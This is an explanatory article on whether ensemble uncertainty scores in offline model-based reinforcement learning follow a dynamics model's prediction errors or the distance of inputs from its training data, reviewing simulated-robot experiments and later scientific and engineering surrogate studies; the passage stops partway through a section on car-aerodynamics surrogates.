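# Whether a learned model's uncertainty tracks its prediction errors or its distance from the training data

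## What a dynamics model's uncertainty is supposed to report

A dynamics model is a function, learned from data, that takes the state of a system and an action and predicts the next state. For example, a model of a cart on a straight track could take the cart's position and velocity (the state) and the force from its motor (the action), and predict the position and velocity a twentieth of a second later. Such models are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. A planner can use the model to compare candidate action sequences without executing them. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) controlled simulated robots this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. A policy can also be trained on experience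 generated by the model. In both cases, each prediction becomes part of the model's next input, and the resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout.

Many dynamics models also output a number for how uncertain each prediction is. This number is most clearly needed in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions and can't try actions in the real environment. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) names healthcare and industrial automation as fields where this restriction makes sense. A fixed dataset seldom covers every state and action, so the model is accurate in some places and wrong in others, and training steers the policy towards whatever the model predicts will earn high reward. If the model wrongly predicts that a cart can pass through the end of its track to a reward on the far side, the policy learns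 to ram the end of the track. The usual name for this is model exploitation, a term used in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022). In online learning the mistake tends to be short-lived, because the policy tries the manoeuvre and fails, which produces data that correct the model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) points out that offline learning lacks this correction, so the algorithm needs advance warning of where the model may be wrong.

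A dynamics model's uncertainty could be meant to be high where its prediction is wrong, or where the input is unlike the training data. Much of the literature treats these as the same thing.

### Means, variances and ensembles

Most of the uncertainty scores in this field start from a construction that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed. Each neural network has two outputs for every quantity it predicts, a mean μ and a variance σ². For a training example with observed outcome y, training minimises

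½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

up to a constant. The second term penalises a miss, and penalises it less if the variance is large; the first term makes a large variance costly in itself. For a fixed mean, the minimum lies where σ² equals the average squared miss. On the training data, then, the learned variance settles near the size of the misses that the network makes there. The loss has no term for inputs outside the data, and Chua and colleagues warn that the variance takes arbitrary values on them.

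An ensemble is a set of such networks that share a design but differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. They trained each one on the full dataset because they found that random resampling made results worse, whereas Chua and colleagues trained each of their five on its own resample. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws its working ensemble from a pool of 100 separately trained models. Whatever the ensemble's size, its members should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

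To turn N members into one prediction, the usual method treats them as an equal-weight mixture. The mixture's mean μ̄ is the average of the members' means, and its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first part is the average learned variance, and the second is the variance of the means, or ensemble disagreement. Suppose three members predict that the cart's next velocity will be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average learned variance is 0.1² = 0.010. The predictions differ from their mean of 1.2 by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so their variance is 0.08 / 3, or about 0.027. The total is 0.037, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19. If all three members had predicted 1.2, the total would have been 0.010. For a state with several components, the calculation is done separately for each.

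Researchers commonly call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as a gust of wind, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Chua and colleagues give the standard view that it should vanish in the limit of infinite data. The learned variance then counts as aleatoric and disagreement as epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys the many attempts to formalise the distinction.

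The aleatoric and epistemic labels are not entirely reliable. The learned variance includes prediction errors of every kind, including those of a network that fits its data poorly. Most of the robot simulators in this literature are deterministic, so their true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and any variance the networks learn there must come from something other than randomness in the physics. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric estimators flagged unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, although in the textbook account only epistemic uncertainty should flag them. The split also depends on what the model can observe, as Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out about robots in *Nothing to Disagree About*. If half the recorded runs took place on a dry track and half on an oiled one,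 and the input does not show which, the model treats the difference in friction as noise, even if an engineer could easily measure it.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call the usual discussion incoherent. One of their results, which applies directly to dynamics models, is that under squared loss, the variance of a predictive distribution equals the predictor's expected loss if outcomes follow that distribution. The variance is therefore the model's forecast of its own error, and whether it matches the actual error must be tested empirically. They also consider it misleading to claim, as is often done, that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs outside the data while aleatoric uncertainty does not, because neither definition guarantees this.

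### Other scores from the same outputs

The total variance, or its square root, is one of several ways to reduce an ensemble to a single number. Yu and colleagues use the largest learned variance. They combine each member's predicted noise level over the components of the state, then take the maximum over members, and they state the result as a standard deviation. Kidambi and colleagues use the largest pairwise difference, max ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖, which is the distance between the two members that disagree most.

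In the velocity example, the largest learned standard deviation is 0.1 and the largest pairwise difference is 0.4. If the members instead predict 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2 with the same standard deviations, the largest pairwise difference rises to 2.0 and the total variance to about 0.68. The largest learned standard deviation stays at 0.1 because it does not depend on the members' means. Conversely, three members that predict the same mean for a very noisy outcome have a pairwise difference of zero.

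*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares these scores in simulation and includes two more. Log-likelihood variance draws a next state from one ensemble member, computes how probable it is under each member, and takes the variance of the logarithms of those probabilities. The leave-one-out score picks a member at random and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its predicted distribution is from the pooled distribution of the rest.

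Recent work still uses the older scores. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates uncertainty as the largest learned standard deviation. However, it describes fixed penalties as the approach of earlier methods, and it produces a set of policies that vary in optimism and pessimism. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the largest pairwise difference to predicted rewards in games with several players. Descriptions of the scores are less precise than the formulas. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as epistemic and estimated by ensemble disagreement, but the formula that Yu and colleagues used contains no difference between members. Anyone who reads that a method penalises "ensemble uncertainty"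 therefore has to check which number it subtracts.

### The bound behind the penalty

Yu and colleagues derived their uncertainty penalty from a bound on how badly a model can mislead a policy. That bound determines what an ideal uncertainty score would measure.

Let f(s, a) be the true next state and f̂(s, a) the model's prediction, both deterministic for simplicity. Let J(π) be the return of policy π in the real environment, meaning its total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and let Ĵ(π) be its return in the model. If the policy runs in the model for the first k steps and in the real environment from then on, its return is J(π) when k = 0 and approaches Ĵ(π) as k grows. Increasing k by one replaces f with f̂ in a single transition. This changes the return by the discounted difference in value between the two possible next states, where a state's value is the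 reward the policy would go on to collect from it in the real environment. The changes over all k add up to the gap between the two returns.

One more assumption turns this into a usable bound. Suppose that the value never changes by more than L per unit of distance between states. Then

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − γL · E[ Σₖ γᵏ ‖f̂(sₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ]

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. In words, the true return is at least the model's return minus a term that grows with the gap between predicted and true next states. That gap is the dynamics error. Yu and colleagues concede that nobody can normally verify the assumption about L. For random dynamics with rewards no larger than r-max in size, they offer a version that replaces the distance with the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state (the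 largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event) and L with r-max / (1 − γ).

If some score u(s, a) is at least as large as the dynamics error for every state and action, a policy trained on the penalised reward r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γL, maximises a lower bound on its true return. This guarantee is lost if u underestimates the error. If u overestimates it, the bound still holds but is weaker, because the trained policy's return is guaranteed only to be at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy accumulates in the model. A score that is very large everywhere therefore guarantees almost nothing. In their practical algorithm, Yu and colleagues use the largest learned standard deviation as u, acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees", and leave λ for the user to tune.

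The inequality does not measure how far an input lies from the training data. The dataset matters only through the model it produced, and an input at any distance from the data incurs no penalty if the prediction there is right. This suited Yu and colleagues, who hoped to train policies that could benefit from leaving the data, and they note that their penalty need not treat all out-of-distribution inputs alike. Kidambi and colleagues also define their target by error. They count a state and action as known if they can guarantee that the total variation distance between model and reality is below a threshold, and they send the policy to a heavily penalised terminal state whenever it enters the unknown region. They use distance from the data as evidence, since they say that two things make a guarantee possible, enough data close to the input and a good representation of the state. They accept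 that an input may count as unknown even though the model is accurate there.

Other researchers want uncertainty to reflect distance from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues test whether uncertainty is high on inputs from an entirely different dataset, because such inputs are far from the training data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, published in 2026, describes the purpose of existing penalties as keeping the policy out of unfamiliar regions. Rigter and colleagues assume that distance and error go together, writing that regions without data have both high epistemic uncertainty and large model errors. Even the argument for MOPO assumes that models get worse further from the data. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and when the dynamics are smooth, distance does limit how wrong a well-fitted smooth model can be. But the assumption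 depends on the model and the environment, and it fails when a model is accurate far from the data or inaccurate close to it.

### Error, distance and changed dynamics

Suppose the dataset holds many hours of the cart driving at no more than 2 m/s on a track with a steel stop at each end. Friction slows the cart by 0.1 m/s in each 0.05-second time step, whatever its speed.

Suppose the cart is in the middle of the track, moving at 4 m/s with the motor off. The nearest training example is 2 m/s slower, a gap as wide as the full range of speeds in the training data. But the same physics applies. The cart moves about 0.2 m and slows to 3.9 m/s, and a model that has learned the rule at low speed will predict exactly that.

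In the next case, the cart is two centimetres from an end stop and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The driver nearly always braked in time during recording, so the data contain only a few collisions, though one happened at almost this position and speed. A model that has smoothed over those few examples predicts that the cart continues at 0.9 m/s, past the end of the track. In reality it bounces back at roughly that speed, so the prediction is wrong by about 1.8 m/s.

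Finally, suppose the track is oiled and the cart starts rolling at 1 m/s in the middle, a situation that appears many times in the dataset. The model predicts 0.9 m/s for the next step, while the cart keeps rolling at 1.0 m/s. The error is small at first, but after half a second the model predicts that the cart has stopped when it is still moving.

| Situation | Input distance | Dynamics error | Rule from input to outcome |
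|---|---|---|---|
| Free motion at 4 m/s | large | close to zero | as in the data |
| Hitting the end stop at 1 m/s | small | large | as in the data |
| Rolling at 1 m/s on an oiled track | close to zero | small per step, adding up | changed |

A score that followed input distance would penalise the fast cart and miss the collision. A score that followed dynamics error in the environment where the data was collected would penalise the collision but not the fast cart. Neither score could react to the oil, however well the ensemble was trained, because each depends only on the state and action, which are the same before and after the oiling. Only a model whose input carries some trace of the change, such as a few recent frames of motion, could respond, and even then it may not. Khan and Šiljak found that a slippery floor more than doubled the error of such a model while its ensemble's disagreement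 fell.

Input distance is also meaningless without a stated metric. Lu and colleagues use the Euclidean distance from a state and action to the nearest point in the dataset. Recording the cart's velocity in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would multiply differences in velocity by a hundred and could change which training example is nearest.

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution p that a model learned from and the distribution q that it meets in use. For an input x and outcome y, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift as q(x) differing from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x), so the inputs change but the rule relating them to outcomes does not. In concept shift, the inputs keep the same distribution and the rule changes. For a dynamics model, x is a state and action and y is the next state, so concept shift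 means that the dynamics have changed. A policy that drives fast, or one that keeps hitting the end stop, produces covariate shift. The model is accurate for one of these two carts and wrong for the other, so detecting covariate shift is not enough to tell whether the model is wrong.

Dynamics often change outside the laboratory. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic signal controller that counts the vehicles in each lane. Once travel patterns change, the same count can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. The benchmark *ODRL* (2024) creates such changes deliberately by scaling the friction or gravity of simulated robots to between 0.1 and 5 times the original. The two kinds of shift are hard to separate when they occur together. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept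 Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in rule becomes ill-defined where the two distributions do not cover the same inputs. For example, if the cart is moving at 4 m/s on an oiled track, the old data contain no outcome at that speed to compare with the new one.

### Ranking and calibration

To find out whether an uncertainty score tracks a model's error or its distance from the training data, experimenters record the score and the actual error or distance for many inputs, then compute how well they agree. They mostly use three statistics to measure this agreement.

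Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how closely the order of the inputs by score matches their order by error, from −1 for reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Linear correlation (Pearson's r) uses the same scale but measures how close the points are to a straight line. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the rank correlation is 1 and the linear correlation is about 0.79. Lu and colleagues trust rank correlation more for comparing scores because outliers and the shape of the distribution don't affect it, and they use linear correlation as an indication of that shape. They compare the scores with squared next-state error, which suits the bound because the gap between predicted and true dynamics in a deterministic simulator is the distance between two states. Squaring that distance doesn't change the ranks, but it can change the linear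 correlation.

The third statistic, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the score separates bad inputs from the rest. The experimenter labels some inputs as bad, for instance the 10% with the largest errors, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input has a higher score than a randomly chosen other one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the experimenter instead labels the inputs farthest from the training data, the AUC measures how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs.

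All three concern ranking, or whether larger errors get larger scores. Calibration concerns whether the predicted size of the errors is right. If a model gives its velocity predictions a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and assumes a normal distribution, about 68% of the true velocities should fall within 0.1 m/s of the predictions. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for errors of 1, 2 and 3 rank the errors perfectly and have a linear correlation of 1 with them, but are too small by a factor of 100. Lu and colleagues discuss their correlations under the heading of calibration, but neither coefficient changes when every score is multiplied by the same positive number, so neither can reveal this kind of error.

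How much that matters depends on what the score is for. MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the error at every input, which good ranking does not ensure. In practice, tuning λ can compensate for a constant factor, so a score proportional to the error would work as well as the error itself. A cut-off like the one Kidambi and colleagues use requires even less, because the score only has to separate acceptable errors from unacceptable ones. But no choice of λ or cut-off can fix a score that is higher for the fast cart than for the collision.

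## Measuring both quantities in the same simulated rollouts

Testing whether an uncertainty score follows dynamics error or input distance requires measuring both for the same predictions. Computing distance requires only the training data, but computing error requires the true next state for every state and action the model imagines, including ones no robot ever reached. A physics simulator can supply those states. Lu and colleagues used one in a 2021 study (published at ICLR 2022) and concluded, "Uncertainty is more correlated with dynamics error than distribution shift," where distribution shift is the distance from an imagined state and action to the nearest training example. They add that a successful penalty can assign very low uncertainty to inputs far from the data.

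### The transfer test and the replay test

The measurements use two robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Hopper is a single jointed leg that moves forward by hopping, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. The training data come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. It has several datasets for each robot, which differ in the policy that produced them. The "random" data come from a policy with random initial weights. The "medium" data are a million steps recorded from a policy whose training was stopped early, and "medium-replay" contains everything that policy experienced in training up to that point. "Medium-expert" mixes expert demonstrations with an equal amount of weaker data. All of a robot's datasets share the same physics, so a model trained on one and tested on another faces covariate shift but no change in dynamics.

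In the transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one dataset and scored its predictions on the other datasets for the same robot. For example, a model trained only on data from a randomly controlled hopper falling over might have to predict the movements of an expertly controlled one. Every transition in this test occurred in the simulator, so the true next state was already recorded.

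A policy that trains inside a model produces different inputs, because training steers it toward states and actions for which the model predicts high reward. To imitate this in the replay test, Lu and colleagues trained policies from four random seeds inside the model for 500 iterations, without an uncertainty penalty. They compared each policy's predicted return with its return in the real environment and kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most. They then ran these policies in the model, recording every uncertainty score at every step, and loaded each simulated state and action into MuJoCo to compute the next state.

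The simulator starts each step from the state the model's rollout has reached, not from where the real robot would have been by then, so each error covers only one step.

Policies trained to exploit a model could all find the same flaw, and thousands of steps would then amount to a single example. To check for this, Lu and colleagues projected 10,000 imagined Hopper steps and 10,000 recorded ones into two dimensions. The imagined steps were about as varied as the recorded ones. They partly overlapped the recorded data and also filled areas where it was sparse.

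### Correlations with dynamics error

All the scores came from the same ensembles, normally of seven networks, so differences between the scores are due to their formulas. The table gives each score's rank correlation with squared next-state error, averaged over datasets.

| Score | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
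| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest learned standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines learned variance and disagreement, scores highest in every column. The largest learned standard deviation is never more than 0.08 behind, though it includes no disagreement. Since the simulators are deterministic, it must reflect where the networks fit badly, which is what the bound behind the penalty requires.

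For HalfCheetah, the correlation drops from 0.82 on other policies' data to 0.61 on exploitative rollouts. Lu and colleagues call the second result relatively poor and conclude that penalties need further work to catch the errors that arise in offline training. For Hopper, the correlation does not drop. So for at least one of the two robots, a test on recorded data overstates how well the scores perform in use.

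The two scores that compare whole predicted distributions do badly, with the partial exception of log-likelihood variance on Hopper. Lu and colleagues suggest that log-likelihood variance does badly because log-likelihoods are too sensitive and because the score was designed for a latent world model with better-behaved dynamics. They suggest that the leave-one-out score does badly because it was designed for online learning, where there is much less data. They don't support either explanation with an experiment, but the results still give reason not to treat "ensemble uncertainty" as one thing, since two formulas applied to the same seven networks can have rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.03 with the same errors.

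Linear correlations are lower, between 0.52 and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation, so multiplying the score by a constant gives only a rough estimate of the error's size. Adding networks to the ensemble sometimes improved a score's ranking and sometimes made it worse, depending on the robot, the dataset and the formula, and it could raise the rank correlation while lowering the linear one. Scores that take a maximum over the networks also tend to grow as networks are added, so a penalty weight tuned for five networks may be wrong for ten.

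Lu and colleagues also report that the ensemble standard deviation reaches higher rank correlations, 0.93 and 0.89, when the transfer test uses the negative log-likelihood of the true next state instead of squared error. But negative log-likelihood depends on the model's stated variance as well as its prediction error, so part of the correlation comes from comparing the model's uncertainty with itself. The squared-error figures are therefore better evidence.

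*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the replay test with 100-step rollouts on 15 datasets, including some for a third robot, Walker2d, and the results were similar. Rank correlations with dynamics error ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for the largest learned standard deviation, from 0.58 to 0.85 for the largest pairwise difference, and from 0.08 to 0.22 for the leave-one-out score.

None of this yet supports the comparison in the finding, because Lu and colleagues report correlations only with error, not with distance. A high correlation with error also can't show on its own which of the two a score tracks, because distance and error are themselves correlated. On six of their datasets, Qiao and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.63 between dynamics error and the distance from a state and action to the nearest training example. The two better ensemble scores averaged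 about 0.7 on the same datasets, so distance alone predicted error almost as well.

### Detecting large errors and distant inputs

The comparison uses a detection test on the replayed rollouts. Suppose there are 1,000 imagined steps, each with an uncertainty score, a dynamics error and an input distance. The experimenter labels the 100 steps with the largest errors, those above the 90th percentile, as "bad" and computes the score's AUC for detecting them. The experimenter then labels the 100 steps farthest from the training data as "bad" instead and computes the AUC again. Only the definition of "bad" changes between the two calculations. Using the 95th or 99th percentile would label 50 or 10 steps as "bad".

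Lu and colleagues first rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, which does not change the ranking of the steps and so does not change the AUC.

They also report average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms. With the steps ranked from highest score to lowest, it is the average, over all bad steps, of the fraction of steps up to and including that one that are bad. A score that ranks every bad step first gets 1, while a random ordering gets roughly the share of bad steps in the whole set, which is 0.10 at the 90th percentile and 0.01 at the 99th.

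The results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots and all datasets, were as follows.

| Steps marked as bad | AUC for error | AUC for distance | Average precision for error | Average precision for distance | Average precision of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

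The uncertainty score detects large errors better than distant inputs at every threshold, but it also tracks distance. One of the farthest 10% of steps gets a higher score than a nearer step about four times in five, well above chance.

The difference in AUC also shrinks towards the extremes, from 0.11 for the top 10% to 0.03 for the top 1%, where the AUC for distance varied by about 0.02 between random seeds. An input in the farthest 1% is thus almost as likely to stand out as a prediction in the worst 1%. However, average precision for the top 1% is still about 1.4 times as high for error as for distance, close to the ratio for the top 10%. The two statistics differ because AUC counts every pair of steps equally, while average precision depends mostly on the steps with the highest scores.

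Those highest scores include many false alarms. An average precision of 0.25 is 25 times better than a random order, but it means that for a typical step in the worst 1%, only about a quarter of the steps ranked at least as high are also in the worst 1%. Some of the others may still have large errors. Including them does little harm if the score is used as a penalty, but a hard cut-off at that level would discard many usable predictions.

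The two scores that did badly before follow distance more closely than error. With the top 10% marked, log-likelihood variance has an AUC of 0.66 for error and 0.74 for distance, and the leave-one-out score has 0.59 and 0.68. The same pattern holds at the other thresholds. Neither score is a good measure of distance, since the ensemble standard deviation beats both at that task too. But these results rule out a general law that anything computed from an ensemble follows error more closely than distance. Lu and colleagues limit their claim to successful penalties, and the scores that fit it are the ones that had already correlated highly with error.

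### A rollout that is wrong near the data and right far from it

Averages over many steps can't show whether error is ever high where distance is low, or the reverse. To check this, Lu and colleagues plotted both along a single imagined rollout, using a neural network model trained on the Hopper medium-expert data. In one stretch, the states and actions closely resemble the training data but the error in the predicted dynamics jumps, as in the example of the cart hitting the end stop. In another, the states and actions look unlike the data but the predictions are accurate, as in the cart's fast run down the middle of the track.

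The error in that rollout comes in spikes. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in five more rollouts drawn at random, in which the model predicts well for a while, makes one or several bad predictions, and then recovers. Recovery here means that the one-step error is low again or the imagined state has returned to a region the data cover, even if the rollout still differs from what would really have happened. For example, if the model wrongly keeps a falling hopper upright and then predicts its next few hops correctly, the error goes back to nearly zero, although the real robot would be lying on the ground.

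This pattern affects how a penalty should work. Kidambi and colleagues end a rollout when it enters the unknown region, which also discards any accurate predictions that would have followed the spike. Lu and colleagues suggest that penalising the bad steps individually and letting the rollout continue may be better, though they did not build an algorithm that does this.

Over 30,000 rollouts, the median error and the median distance both rose with the number of steps. The only clear exception was HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, where Lu and colleagues think the policy had failed to exploit the model. They also found that stretches of high distance tend to follow error spikes, but left the reason to future work. One likely reason is that each prediction becomes the next input. A bad prediction can put the simulated robot in a state that appears nowhere in the recorded data, so the high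 distance is partly a consequence of the earlier error. The model may then predict well or badly from that state.

This makes the AUCs harder to interpret. If late steps tend to be both farther from the data and less accurate, a score that only rose with time would detect both better than chance. A score that responded only to error would also detect some distant inputs, because the two occur together. Comparing steps with similar errors at different distances, or steps at similar distances with different errors, would help separate the two. Lu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

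Lu and colleagues also don't report how often each combination occurs. One rollout is enough to prove that a model can be accurate far from its data and wrong close to it, but not to show whether this happens at one step in five or one in a thousand. They suggest that model-based methods may succeed because they generate unfamiliar but accurate experience, which methods that penalise every unfamiliar action would suppress. This could explain much of the success only if such steps were common.

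### Weak points of the comparison

The simulator measures dynamics error directly, but the distance depends on the choice of metric. Lu and colleagues compare their Euclidean distance to one in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, by Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020). However, Lu and colleagues don't mention scaling the components of the state and action, whereas Dadashi and colleagues divide each one by its standard deviation in the expert data so that none dominates because of its units.

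This could matter a good deal for Hopper. The documentation of Gym, the software library that provides these robots, lists 11 numbers in the state, starting with the hopper's height in metres and its angles in radians. The documentation of Gymnasium, Gym's successor, says that velocities follow the positions and that the action consists of three torques between −1 and 1. If the distance is unscaled, a difference of half a metre in height adds a hundredth as much to the squared distance as a difference of 5 radians per second in one joint's speed. Differences in action also add little, since fully reversing a torque changes it by only 2 units.

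A poor distance metric lowers the AUC for distance even when the uncertainty score is good. Suppose a score tracked unfamiliarity perfectly, but half of the steps marked as distant were typical steps marked that way only because of their units. The score would rank the truly distant steps correctly and the others at random, giving an AUC of about 0.75. The measured value was 0.79. The gap could still be real, and a better metric might even widen it. But with only one metric tested, there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to the uncertainty score and how much to the metric. Lu and colleagues attribute the weak detection of distance to feature collapse, in which a network gives distant inputs similar internal representations, but their experiment does not rule out the metric as an alternative explanation.

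The squared error also adds components in different units, but this affects the score less. The standard deviation for a joint's velocity has the same units as the error in that velocity, so a component that dominates the uncertainty will often dominate the error too. The distance formula does not create a similar link between distance and uncertainty.

An imagined state may also be physically impossible, such as one with the hopper's foot below the floor. MuJoCo will still compute a next state, but that result can't be checked against a real hopper, and the "true" outcome depends on how the simulator treats an overlap between two solid bodies. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some imagined states may be inadmissible. They found that the simulator could process almost any combination of state and action unless the values were abnormally large, in which case they clipped the state to lie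 between −10 and 10. Clipping alters the most extreme states, which are also among the most likely to fall in the top 1%. The transfer test avoids the problem because a simulated robot reached all of its states, and the correlations with error there are just as high or higher. But the detection test, the only one to include distance, used only imagined rollouts.

The deterministic physics also favours the ensemble standard deviation. If the hopper were walking in gusty wind, a good model would predict a large variance because the wind would make the next state uncertain. The total variance would be high, but the dynamics error, the gap between the predicted and true distributions, could be close to zero. The ensemble standard deviation and the largest learned standard deviation would then probably track error less closely. The largest pairwise difference would probably be affected less because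 it leaves out the predicted noise. Lu and colleagues note that research on offline model-based learning had so far covered only deterministic environments, and they suggest applying their tests to random ones.

Finally, the policies in the replay test trained without a penalty, as did those of Qiao and colleagues. This is a sensible way to find a model's flaws, but in practice the scores are used to penalise the policy. Once the penalty is part of the reward, the policy learns to avoid errors with high scores, while errors with low scores stay about as rewarding as before. The steps that a penalised policy visits could therefore show a weaker link between score and error than the steps measured here. For example, if every member of an ensemble predicts with small variance that the cart can pass through its end stop, the penalty there is small and the policy still learns to ram the stop.

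## Measurements on other tasks and in scientific simulation

Lu and colleagues took their measurements on two simulated robots that learn to move forwards. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, looked at tasks that take a robot further from its data. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from training a HalfCheetah to run as fast as possible, but the new policy is rewarded for jumping as high as possible. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot that was rewarded for running fast must now run 30 degrees away from its original direction. For both tasks, they scaled the model's error and the largest learned variance to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict error from variance. The line fits badly, and they suggest that this may be the main reason methods with uncertainty penalties do worse on such tasks. They plot the fit but give no coefficient.

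This result is compatible with the high rank correlations from the simulated rollouts. Jumping leads to states that running rarely produces, and even on ordinary rollouts the scores ranked errors less well for HalfCheetah than for Hopper. Fitting a straight line is also a stricter test than comparing rankings, because a few very large errors can determine the slope.

The plot also covers only one score, the learned variance. Yu, Kumar and colleagues extend their conclusion to MOReL, but MOReL uses the largest pairwise difference between ensemble members, which they did not plot. They also did not measure input distance, so the learned variance may or may not have followed it on these tasks.

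### A plasma model and a turbulence model

Scientists and engineers often train a network as a surrogate, a fast replacement for a slow simulation. Most surrogates predict a single answer instead of a next state, but researchers can test them the same way, because running the simulation gives the true answer for any input.

One such surrogate predicts how quickly plasma becomes unstable in a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section tends to drift up or down towards the wall, and the control system needs to know how fast the drift grows. The standard solver takes about three minutes to compute this growth rate. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained a network that takes 35 milliseconds. They used plasma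 states recorded on one tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, and synthetic states for another, SPARC. They trained five copies from different random seeds and used the standard deviation of the five predictions as the uncertainty.

They measured distance with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

where x is a list of the input's scalar parameters, m is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix. It is roughly the number of standard deviations between an input and the centre of the training data, and changing the units of a parameter does not affect it. Ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.73 with this distance. It also followed error. In the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement, the mean error was 3.1 per second, and in the quarter with the most it was 18.3 per second.

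In this problem, unusual inputs are also harder to predict. The largest errors on SPARC occur when the plasma is very elongated and close to the wall, and Kumar and colleagues use high elongation as one of their criteria for extrapolation. Disagreement did not grow quite as fast as the errors. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 94.1% on C-Mod but only 88.7% on the most extreme SPARC cases.

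Prediction error and distance from the training data are easier to tell apart in a study of turbulence. A turbulence closure is a formula for the effects of turbulent motion that a flow simulation does not resolve. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate a closure with two inputs, which measure how strongly the fluid is deforming and rotating. They knew the exact formula, so they could compute the error at each of 490,000 points on a grid. They divided the inputs into two regions where the formula switches from one expression to another, trained 40 small networks on one region, and tested them on both.

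When Grogan and colleagues trained on one region, the largest error was not at the input farthest from the training data. The uncertainty of four other methods simply increased with distance, so it did not match this pattern. One of the four was an exact Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty at a point depends on its distance from the training points. The ensemble's disagreement matched the errors better than a simple increase with distance would have, but it was too small at the border of the training data, where error rises sharply. When they trained on the other region instead, the ensemble was overconfident in the region left out of training.

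They base these comparisons on maps of error and uncertainty rather than correlation coefficients. They judge from the same maps that the Gaussian process modelled uncertainty best and the ensemble second best, although the ensemble did better on likelihood. Distance from the training data can evidently be a useful guide even when it does not show where the error is largest.

### Cars, wings and crash tests

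The most detailed comparison comes from computer-aided engineering (CAE). In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test set had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a fairly similar rear, and 100 estates, whose blunt rear is quite different.

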